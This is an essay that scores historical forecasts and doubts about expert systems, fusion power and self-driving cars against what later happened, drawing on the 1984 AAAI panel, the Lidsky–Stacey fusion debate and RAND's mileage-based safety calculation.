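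Rules also affect each other. If the manufacturer in the example starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will still add a separate one, and the customer may pay for an unnecessary cabinet and power supply. The mistake shows up two rules away from its cause. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 2,500, the size XCON soon reached, contains 3.1 million. Most pairs never interact, but maintainers have to find the ones that do. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

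John McCarthy, who had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958, described a third problem in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). He called expert systems "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually give no sign when a question falls outside it. His example was MYCIN. If a doctor types in that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhea too.

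A programmer could add a rule about cholera, but that would fix only the cholera case. MYCIN did not represent death or doctors, or predict what a treatment would do. To identify the danger without such a rule, a program would have to represent two simultaneous processes, the drug killing the bacteria and the patient losing fluid. According to McCarthy, finding a convenient way to express simultaneous processes was a major unsolved problem. He also doubted that rules were the right form for everyday facts. People who know that colliding objects often make a noise can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why they heard nothing, whereas a rule ties the fact to one of these uses.

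McCarthy reported that MYCIN scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease, and he told his audience that many useful programs, including chess programs, needed no common sense. He questioned only how far the method would extend, and he attached no date to that doubt.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that people rely less on explicit rules as they move through five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names, whereas an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and usually can't say how. In their view, a knowledge engineer who asks an expert for rules gets the ones the expert followed as a beginner and no longer uses. They concluded that expert systems could become competent but would generally fall short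 of real experts. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers he heard about once a second while playing very fast games. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he was not choosing his moves by conscious calculation.

MYCIN's test results seem to contradict the brothers, but the specialists it was compared with had to work the same way as the program. This probably took away much of what the brothers thought experts rely on, such as looking at the patient. Still, I think their argument matters less for deciding whether an expert system is worth buying. DEC, for example, wanted orders without missing parts, which required only competence.

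### The Austin panel

Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the August 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. The association's magazine printed the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years, and sketched a worst case for five years ahead. In that scenario, DARPA's program collapses because its vehicles won't drive. Japan's Fifth Generation project fails, and the government immediately gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. Some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter".

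McDermott then said he did not think this was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so that it would not happen.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. When a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes. He considered the press irrelevant and big business dangerous. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain at the top of the Defense Department when those groups disappointed them. Schank also recalled that Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he thought he could deliver in ten years. He admitted that he hadn't, and he now thought that even fifty might not be enough. He urged students to do science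 instead of building yet another expert system.

Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had spent part of that week discussing AI with members of the public. He found their fears about jobs and privacy as strong as their hopes, and thought researchers should address those fears. He also found that people expected so little practical use from AI that he had to keep suggesting possibilities.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University argued that AI had already proved its worth. He blamed the trouble on a belief that simple designs could do anything if they were big and fast enough, and he imitated the believers: "Let's run 30,000 rules." DARPA's plan had called for 30,000. He expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting, much as he thought biotechnology's had.

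XCON's creator, John McDermott, disputed the premise. He listed what customers might get wrong: what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes. In each case, he thought, disappointed customers would learn something and carry on. When someone in the audience asked which systems besides XCON had succeeded, he named several but admitted he didn't know how companies were using the ones he hadn't worked on.

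Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, predicted "a lot of failure" and a shake-out among the makers of AI machines and expert systems. But he expected enough successes to keep the government interested, and thought its funding would probably grow. When a questioner recalled that DARPA had cut back its research on speech understanding in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a similar cut at "nil", partly because the agency's director, Cooper, supported the work so enthusiastically. Cooper left the following July, according to the list of officials in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

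Another questioner asked the whole panel whether AI would be a commercial success within ten to fifteen years. Schank and John McDermott replied by discussing what should count as AI, and nobody gave a date or a probability.

### Believed, but not acted on

There were other warnings like these. In 1983 McCarthy, then president of the AAAI, used his message in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 4, No. 4) to call for more emphasis on basic research. By September 1984 the association had set up a committee on the subject, with McCarthy as chairman. Polit ended his account of XCON's success by warning other companies against inflated expectations.

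People who controlled money seem to have believed much of this. Ohlander himself forecast the shake-out, and a man from one of America's fifty largest companies told the panel that his four-person AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI". But investment continued. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites typical estimates of about $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 alone, the year after the panel.

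One reason is that none of the panelists asked anyone to spend less. They wanted more science, better training and more careful claims, and an investor could agree with all of that and still not know when to sell. Several also had a stake in the boom. Schank had just started a company, and John McDermott had founded one too. In a draft apparently from 1982, McCarthy explained that he was about to criticize expert systems and did not want people saying that "Even McCarthy is ready to give up on AI".

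DARPA changed course only after a skeptic took charge of its computing office. Jack Schwartz wrote a pessimistic assessment of expert systems in 1987, became head of the office that November, and ended the contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. The historians quoted in *ARPA and SCI* conclude that the two companies had attempted something impossible at the time. Computers did become fast enough, but nobody knew how to make such large sets of rules work.

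### Checking the worst case

The part about DARPA came closest to happening. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its self-driving land vehicle. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the cancellation of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. The agency's leaders then moved the money toward high-performance computing, although speech recognition had made good progress. There is little sign that the angry company presidents Schank described influenced the cuts. *Communications of the ACM* mentions disappointing results and general budget cuts.

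The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. These were expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, and Senator explains that the makers of specialized machines could not keep up. The collapse had little to do with the difficulty of giving programs common sense or collecting rules, because a company that had solved both problems would still have had no reason to buy the more expensive machine. Ohlander, the most confident panelist about government funding, had foreseen a shake-out in machines.

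The Fifth Generation Project missed its most ambitious goals. Phillips lists later writers' explanations, including excessive expectations and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. But the project ran until 1992, as planned, and Japan stayed in computing.

Not every start-up failed, either. Senator traces the four best-known expert-system companies. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. They had shrunk or changed their business, but all four outlived the five-year deadline by many years. The claim in Communications of the ACM that the disaster unfolded "just as described" therefore goes too far. The milder version happened, with a long decline in funding and prestige.

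Drew McDermott had called the milder version unlikely too. If he meant a 10% chance, his Brier score is 0.81, which is poor. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* presents him as having foreseen it all and leaves out the odds he gave. He deserves credit for describing the danger clearly, but his forecast was wrong. Ohlander's "nil", taken literally, would get an infinitely bad log score if the cuts of 1987 and 1988 count as the kind of event he ruled out.

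### Systems that stayed, and Cyc

Defenders of expert systems can reply that many worked. A Computer History Museum panel, *Expert Systems* (1985), counted several hundred in industrial use. In 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, a number critics often quote. Even if each cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million, well below the savings DEC reported. But few other companies could afford such a team or had a problem that suited the method so well.

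The military also got a useful planning tool out of Strategic Computing. DART helped organize supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the program's historians also report that DART saved more than all of Strategic Computing had cost.

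Successes like these were easy to overlook. Database companies such as Oracle built rule-processing into their ordinary products, where few customers would have thought of it as AI. People from the industry told Phillips that they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded. Judging the boom only by what was still called AI in 1995 therefore makes the skeptics look more accurate than they were.

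Douglas Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, accepted McCarthy's diagnosis that expert systems lacked common sense and set out to supply it. In the mid-1980s he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge in a form that a program could reason with. He estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. This forecast was better than most because it specified both the amount of work and the expected result.

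Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and has grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's grand vision did not materialize. One reason, according to Communications of the ACM, is that nobody could build a single consistent store of knowledge. Large language models later picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from internet text, without anyone first writing it down as rules. They started with reading, which Lenat had expected to be the last stage.

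## Fusion: doubts that working physics would become affordable power

Companies could buy an expert system and find out within a few years whether it was worth its price, but nobody has yet been able to do this with a fusion power plant. Physicists have worked on fusion since the early 1950s, and they have often expected a working reactor within about twenty years. The best-known skeptic, the nuclear engineer Lawrence Lidsky of MIT, questioned fusion's affordability more than its timeline. He thought that the physics might well succeed and that no electricity company would want the result.

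### Four arrival criteria

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The easiest reaction uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is radioactive and scarce, so a power plant would have to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium.

The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and no solid container could hold it. Most researchers therefore use a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. The main alternative is to fire lasers at a small pellet of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart.

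Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium is charged, so in a tokamak it stays in the plasma and helps keep it hot. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out. The physicist Daniel Jassby points out that neutrons carry 80% of the energy. A plant would catch them in a blanket, a thick layer around the chamber, and use the heat to drive a turbine.

People who say that fusion "works" may have any of four arrival criteria in mind:

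1. The fuel releases more energy than the machine puts into it.
2. The whole plant generates more electricity than it uses.
3. A plant supplies electricity to the grid.
4. The electricity is cheap enough to compete with other sources.

The gap between the first two is larger than it looks. Suppose heaters deliver 50 megawatts to a plasma and fusion adds another 50, so the machine breaks even on the first criterion. If a turbine turns 40% of the combined 100 megawatts of heat into electricity, it supplies 40 megawatts. But if the heaters waste half their power, they need 100. At these efficiencies, fusion must release four times as much power as the heaters deliver to the plasma before the plant can run its own heaters, and the magnets and pumps need power too.

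### Dates and budgets

In 1953 a reactor student named Dusbabek heard that a commercial fusion reactor was about 20 years away. In February 1979 four American groups were racing to control a fusion reaction, and according to the San Diego Reader nearly everyone involved thought the race would end by 1981. The National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* was more careful, judging that researchers had nearly demonstrated scientific feasibility but had yet to test the engineering, environmental effects and cost.

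By 1994 Dusbabek had lost patience with fusion forecasts. He had plotted the estimated wait for a commercial reactor against the year of each estimate, and found that it had grown from 20 years to about 40. If the wait kept doubling every 40 years, he wrote to fellow members of the American Nuclear Society, forecasters in 2030 would predict a reactor for 2110. His letter is in a file of newsletter clippings that opens with *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*.

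Supporters of fusion reasonably reply that governments never provided the funding that the early dates assumed. A 1976 US government plan set out several schedules for magnetic fusion, each tied to a level of funding, with more money bringing a demonstration plant sooner. If the money never comes, such a forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

The American budget did shrink, by more than half in 15 years according to a fusion supporter who answered Dusbabek in the same newsletter. In late 1993 magnetic fusion received $348 million a year. The next big machine, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER), would have cost at least $7.5 billion, or more than 21 years of that budget. Even a quarter share would have taken the whole budget for more than five years. The reply is right about the 1976 plan because nobody ever tested its faster schedules.

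Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the whole delay. Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, mentions that fusion budgets in Europe and Japan had been growing. Neither has produced a fusion power plant. ITER later got its money. A 1992 article in *Scientific American* gave its completion date as 2005, but governments did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006, so politics can explain why it missed that date. Twenty years after the agreement, however, the machine is still unfinished. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution alone has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. More money in 1976 would probably have brought fusion closer, but ITER's delays suggest that it would not have kept fusion on schedule.

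### Lidsky's argument

Lidsky had worked on fusion for about twenty years and helped run MIT's Plasma Fusion Center. In October 1983 MIT's magazine, *Technology Review*, published his article "The Trouble with Fusion", which Stacey later quoted at length to refute it.

Lidsky began with the choice of fuel. Deuterium and tritium react most easily, so they make sense for physicists who want to produce a burning plasma. He agreed that producing one would be "a scientific triumph". But the reaction releases very energetic neutrons, which weaken the metal of the chamber wall by knocking its atoms out of position and also make the metal radioactive.

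He then added up the size of the machine. A plasma that kept itself burning would need a radius of at least two to three meters. Even if physicists could make the plasma smaller, he argued, the wall would still need a radius of about three meters, because a smaller one could not carry away the heat. The blanket and a shield, each half a meter to a meter thick, would surround the wall, and a meter of magnets would surround them. The result is a tube about five meters in radius, which engineers would have to bend into a ring.

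Such a reactor has a low power density. A fission reactor, the ordinary kind of nuclear reactor, produces the same power in about a tenth of the volume, so the owner of a fusion plant would have to buy far more structure for each unit of electricity. Lidsky also calculated that, for equal rates of heat transfer, the fusion reactor's wall would face ten times the flow of neutrons that fission fuel does.

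Finally, he expected a machine this large and complex to break down often. Downtime matters a great deal when the fuel costs almost nothing and the plant costs billions, because the owner pays for construction whether or not the plant runs. If a plant runs 60% of the time instead of 90%, the construction cost per unit of electricity is 50% higher.

He concluded, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." He gave no date or probability. He wanted research to continue but shift to fuels such as hydrogen and boron, which release few or no neutrons, and he admitted that this was a high-risk bet.

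### Stacey's reply

Weston Stacey, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote his rebuttal sixteen years later and could draw on reactor designs that Lidsky had not seen.

| Lidsky's objection | Stacey's answer |
|---|---|
| The wall needs a radius of about 3 meters | About 1.5 meters with stainless steel and water cooling, and less than 1 meter with materials then under development |
| Neutrons damage the structure | Steel within a few centimeters of the plasma would need replacing about once a year, but parts more than half a meter away would last as long as the plant |
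| Power density is too low | The larger volume is mostly vacuum, and what counts is the cost of electricity |
| The machine is too complex to be reliable | Jet airliners are complex too, and engineers had already spent about 1,500 person-years on a detailed design for ITER |
| Researchers should switch to neutron-free fuels | These have a power density 50 to 100 times lower and make the heat problem worse |

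Stacey's best answer is that the neutron-free fuel Lidsky proposed would have worsened a problem Lidsky himself had raised, that the reactor wall could not carry away enough heat. With deuterium and tritium, neutrons carry 80% of the energy through the wall and release it deep in the blanket, so at most 20% reaches the wall's surface as heat. Without neutrons, nearly all of the energy could land on that surface, up to five times as much.

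Stacey also has the better argument on size, at least on paper. A detailed 1997 study produced a design for a 1,000-megawatt reactor with a wall radius of 1.4 meters. But he was comparing Lidsky's reactor with one that relied on better plasma control and new alloys, and nobody had tried either in a working reactor. He conceded that neutron damage still needed substantial research.

Evidence since 1999 has shifted in Lidsky's favor on complexity. Stacey's main example was ITER, whose design had passed reviews in Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States. Its partners later chose a smaller version, which has still been hard to build. According to a letter in the magazine Inference, ITER's great size and complex organization have made construction "painfully slow". ITER can't yet show whether a finished machine would be reliable, but it does support the descriptions "large" and "expensive".

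Stacey's own projections largely support Lidsky's argument on price. He projected that in the middle of the 21st century fusion electricity would cost about 25% more than electricity from coal, 50% more than from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as from natural gas. He noted that these figures excluded any carbon dioxide tax and any saving on nuclear waste, and that the gap had been narrowing. A high enough carbon tax could make fusion cheaper than coal and gas, but it would not close the gap with fission. Lidsky had wanted a power source significantly better than existing ones, and Stacey was projecting one that would cost up to twice as much. His comparison also left out solar and wind power, which have since become much cheaper.

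### Critics who went further

In March 1997 *Physics Today* printed letters from three prominent critics under a headline that ruled out "fusion power to the people" in the 21st century. William Parkins, a retired fission engineer, called fusion reactors hopeless. He argued that a fusion reactor would have to be enormous because its heat must be collected outside the plasma, while a fission reactor can be cooled from inside. He also expected the vacuum vessel to leak and thought repairing it by remote control was unimaginable.

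Stacey answered that half a meter of blanket would protect the vessel and that crews had already found and repaired leaks in large tokamaks. He acknowledged that those machines weren't radioactive, and radioactivity is a large part of the difficulty Parkins described. Still, Parkins was too quick to call an unsolved problem "insurmountable", much as Dreyfus had been with computers.

James Krumhansl, a former president of the American Physical Society, made a more modest complaint. He thought too little was known about what the reactor walls could survive, and wanted about a third of the American fusion budget to go to materials and engineering. Stacey thought Krumhansl underestimated the existing research but agreed that it needed more money.

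Chauncey Starr, who had led the electricity industry's research institute, argued that engineers in the early days of fission had also been optimistic because of paper designs, and that fission had then run into severe difficulties. His comparison relies only on the tendency of nuclear plant designers to underestimate costs, so it applies whether the wall is one meter from the center of the plasma or three. ITER has since become another example of that tendency.

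Stacey questioned the critics' motives. He noted that Starr was worried about losing funding for fission, and that Starr and Parkins were repeating opinions more than twenty years old. These points are fair, but Stacey was himself arguing for federal support of fusion. Other defenders could cite independent judges. According to a letter in Physics Today (1997), outside reviewers, including a presidential panel in 1995, had repeatedly praised the research.

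The critics included Robert Hirsch, who had headed the government's fusion office in the early 1970s. *Fusion Research with a Future*, which he wrote with two colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called for the program to end its "dead-end focus" and explore other routes to fusion power. The three estimated that a fusion reactor's core would cost 30 times as much as a fission reactor's. Stacey replied that the ratio was misleading because a fission core is usually less than 10% of the cost of building a plant.

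His reply is weaker than it seems. If the core is 10% of the cost of a fission plant and a fusion core costs 30 times as much, the whole fusion plant costs 3.9 times as much. If the core is only 2%, the plant still costs nearly 1.6 times as much. Cheap fuel would offset some of the difference. Hirsch's figure may have been wrong, as Stacey suspected, but if it was right, the core's small share of plant cost does not remove fusion's cost disadvantage.

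Robert Bussard, Hirsch's former assistant director, wanted Congress to cut the fusion budget to zero and then start again with new managers and smaller machines. He had founded a company to build a small tokamak but could not convince government reviewers that it would withstand its own magnetic forces. Like Lidsky and Hirsch, he doubted the main method but was optimistic about another that had much less evidence behind it.

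### Who listened to Lidsky

Lidsky said at the time that he published the article because "I couldn't get an internal discussion going." He said some colleagues did not care and some did not want to know. According to MIT News' *Retired MIT Professor Lidsky dies; questioned fusion power research*, he resigned his position at the Plasma Fusion Center shortly after the article appeared but remained a professor at MIT until he retired. He became an advocate of a fission reactor that could not melt down. After Lidsky died, Jeffrey Freidberg, the head of his department, said Lidsky's messages had not always been warmly received but had "stood the test of time".

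Congress cut fusion funding by 5% in the year after the article. The only evidence that Lidsky caused the cut is its timing, and the obituary doesn't credit him with it. A budget that halves in 15 years falls by about 4.5% a year on average. If the two figures treat inflation in the same way, the 5% cut was close to what the existing decline would have produced without him.

His article remained part of political debate for years. In November 1993 a coalition that claimed to represent over 80 environmental and citizens' groups named him in a plan to cut the magnetic fusion budget from $348 million to $50 million and spend more on renewable energy. President Clinton's transition team had rejected a similar plan the year before. The $50 million figure came from a Senate bill that allowed this amount if the government abandoned ITER. But the bill was meant to get ITER built, and it authorized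 $425 million for fusion in 1995.

Even a skeptic in high office could fail to get fusion's budget cut. In 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins, who had worked on fusion in the 1950s, recommended scaling back the program. Its funding then rose from $287 million to $337 million in a year, according to Michael McKenna, an energy analyst writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Stacey nevertheless wrote in 1999 that decision-makers' opinions were closer to those of a "small, but articulate and persistent" group of critics than to those of most fusion researchers. Even if he was right, this does not show that the critics had persuaded them. Governments had already waited forty years for a reactor, and oil had become cheaper, so they had other reasons to lose interest.

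### The forecasts in December 2026

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, achieved ignition, meaning that a fuel pellet released more energy than the laser light had delivered to the target. NIF had missed its first deadline, and critics had doubted that it would ever succeed. McKenna had complained in 1994 that researchers always promised ignition within a few years, "but it never happens". Critics who meant "never" were wrong, but those who only expected ignition to come much later than promised were right. The scientists who expected a controlled reaction by 1981 were about four decades too early.

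NIF met only the first of the four criteria, since its lasers draw far more energy from the grid than the pellet releases. A note from Harvard's Belfer Center judged that NIF fell short of a practical power source by a much larger factor than the best tokamaks did. So NIF is further from the fourth criterion than tokamaks that have not met the first. In August 2026 it was still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

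Construction of ITER has sped up. Its builders installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor chamber almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, and the other two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER is an experiment, however, and will not supply electricity.

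Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which came out of MIT in 2018, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC, with stronger magnets. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company predicts that fusion in SPARC will release more than ten times the energy put into the plasma. With the efficiencies in the earlier example, that would power the heaters with a good deal left over. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), CFS's first power plant, ARC, is due in the early 2030s and would supply about 400 megawatts.

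That date can be compared with two earlier ones. In 2015, engineers at MIT suggested that a compact reactor might take as little as a decade. That decade has passed without such a reactor, although "as little as" described a best case, not a forecast. Mumgaard later spoke of fusion power on the grid "in 15 years", as quoted in The New Neo's *Are we close to making fusion power practical?* If the 15 years are counted from the company's founding, they end in 2033, and the company's schedule still meets that deadline.

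Dusbabek's curve has done badly so far. It implies that people in 2026 should be predicting a commercial reactor in about 70 years, but CFS says less than ten. CFS may be wrong, but Dusbabek was forecasting what people would promise. The European Commission is more cautious than CFS. It wants rules and financing in place by 2034 so that companies can build Europe's first commercial plants, but it has set no date for electricity.

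Helion, which is backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has changed its criteria as well as its dates. It first said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using more electricity than it makes. Helion said that "net electricity" was poorly defined, but the term ordinarily means making more electricity than the machine uses, which is the second criterion above. The company's first power plant, Orion, was supposed to start producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year, and full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030.

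Helion's method resembles what Lidsky recommended. The company uses deuterium and helium-3, which release far fewer neutrons than deuterium and tritium, and plans to recover electricity directly from the plasma instead of boiling water. Critics raise objections like Stacey's. Such fuels react less readily, and the plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Another physicist, Karl Lackner, doubts that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion answers that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than older estimates assume.

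Lidsky's own claim remains untested, because no one has yet had a working fusion plant to accept or reject. Private investors disagree with him. CFS has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of all the money raised by fusion companies, which would put the total at roughly $13 billion. Microsoft has also signed a contract for electricity from Orion but has not yet received any.

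## Self-driving cars: doubts about rare road situations

People in more than a dozen American cities can now order a driverless taxi. Executives had promised such cars for 2018 or 2020, which was too early, but some skeptics expected them to take longer than they did. Many skeptics argued that software would learn ordinary driving quickly, and that engineers would then spend many years on rare situations.

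### Promises from 2012 to 2020

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. Large carmakers soon set dates of their own. In March 2017 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and retired MIT professor, copied about twenty such forecasts from a web page, before most of them were due. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the eighteen forecasts then due had come true. Brooks judges strictly, but several of them would have failed under a lenient standard too. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) reports that Ford, which had aimed for 2021, shut down its joint venture with Volkswagen after the two companies had spent $3.6 billion.

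Elon Musk of Tesla has missed the most dates. In 2015 he forecast that a fully autonomous Tesla would be ready in 2018 and have regulators' approval by 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). In April 2019 he promised a million robotaxis in 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of that year, according to Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020). No Tesla robotaxis were on the road by then. Brooks thinks these forecasts raised Tesla's share price, so Musk had little reason to stop making them.

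Other doubters also published dates. The technology columnist Robert Cringely (2019) was proved right nine months after he published *Self driving cars wont happen this year no matter what Elon says*. Chris Urmson, who had helped start Google's project and then founded a competitor, Aurora, forecast when the first small fleets would appear and when self-driving cars would be everywhere, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*

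| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Google's cars began driving near Phoenix with nobody inside in late 2017 |
| Chairman of Daimler | 2014 | Fully autonomous cars could be ready by 2025 | Daimler announced a "reality check" in 2019 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Full autonomy in 2018 | Missed |
| Brooks | January 2018 | No driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2022 | Cruise, owned by General Motors, started one in 2022 |
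| Cringely | March 2019 | No self-driving cars that year | Right |
| Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None |
| Urmson, Aurora | June 2019 | A few hundred or few thousand vehicles within five years, and 30 to 50 years until they are everywhere | First part about right, second part open |

### Why the last failures take longest

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself, with people inside, for 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers an hour. Thirty years later, companies were only starting to let cars drive on public roads with nobody in them.

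Cars have to keep to a lane and stop at red lights on every trip, so engineers see any failure within hours and soon have thousands of examples to learn from. Many other situations are each very rare. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet one every 100 miles on average. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves by 2015. With these invented numbers, they would have met 13,000 odd situations, but 88% of the kinds would never have come up. Even if the engineers had fixed every problem they saw, the cars would still have met an unfamiliar situation every 114 miles, instead of every 100.

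Real roads are easier to handle than this, because some odd situations are much more common than others and what software learns from one can help with another. A car that can steer around a fallen ladder can probably steer around a fallen mattress. Optimists and doubters disagree mainly about how much of what the software learns carries over to new situations.

Some of the situations that caused trouble were not very rare. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road near Phoenix. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*, the software did not recognize her at first, then labeled her a vehicle and later a bicycle, and failed to predict where she was heading. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, thought fairly common features of city and freeway driving had been enough to delay the industry.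 In 2017 he had also worried about problems that have little to do with steering, such as temporary signs, instructions from police officers, and streets where nobody can drive without breaking a rule.

Rare situations can also happen to many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 the power failed across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections. This risk would barely have shown up in an average over millions of miles.

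Companies launched self-driving services partly by avoiding difficult situations. When Brooks rode with Cruise in San Francisco in 2022, the service ran only in good weather, from about 10:30 at night to 5 in the morning. The cars made three right turns to avoid a difficult left, and took about twice as long as a human driver would have. Brooks had predicted in 2018 that companies would start in certain parts of certain cities, perhaps only at certain times of day.

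### How many miles would prove it safe?

Even if engineers had solved every rare situation, they would have had trouble proving it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they were safe. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ.

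To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no worse than *F*, the test has to be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ ln(20) / *F*.

The last step works because ln(1 − *F*) almost equals −*F* when *F* is tiny. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and *F* is 0.0000000109, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

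A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test, since it would be involved in about three deaths over that distance. Even a car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The human average also includes drunk drivers. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers travel roughly 200 million miles per death, and showing that a car matches them would take about 600 million miles without one. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same test would take less than four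 million miles.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one safety researcher objected that RAND's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers take precautions when they build a car and so already have some confidence in it, and the useful question is how much test driving adds to that confidence. He still found such calculations worthwhile, because companies keep claiming that their cars are very safe after driving far too few miles to show it. Engineers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with an old version may be weak evidence about the safety of a new one.

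The calculation is sound, but it was a poor guide to when driverless taxis would arrive. Kalra and Paddock showed that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. Regulators let companies carry passengers without that proof, so the companies could collect miles much faster. Waymo now drives enough in California alone to cover 275 million miles in about two years. Kalra and Paddock called for other ways to show safety and for rules that could change with the technology, but they did not forecast a delay.

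### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish the size of each city's fleet, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The estimates for all its cities total at least 3,600 cars, about twice a similar estimate from August 2025.

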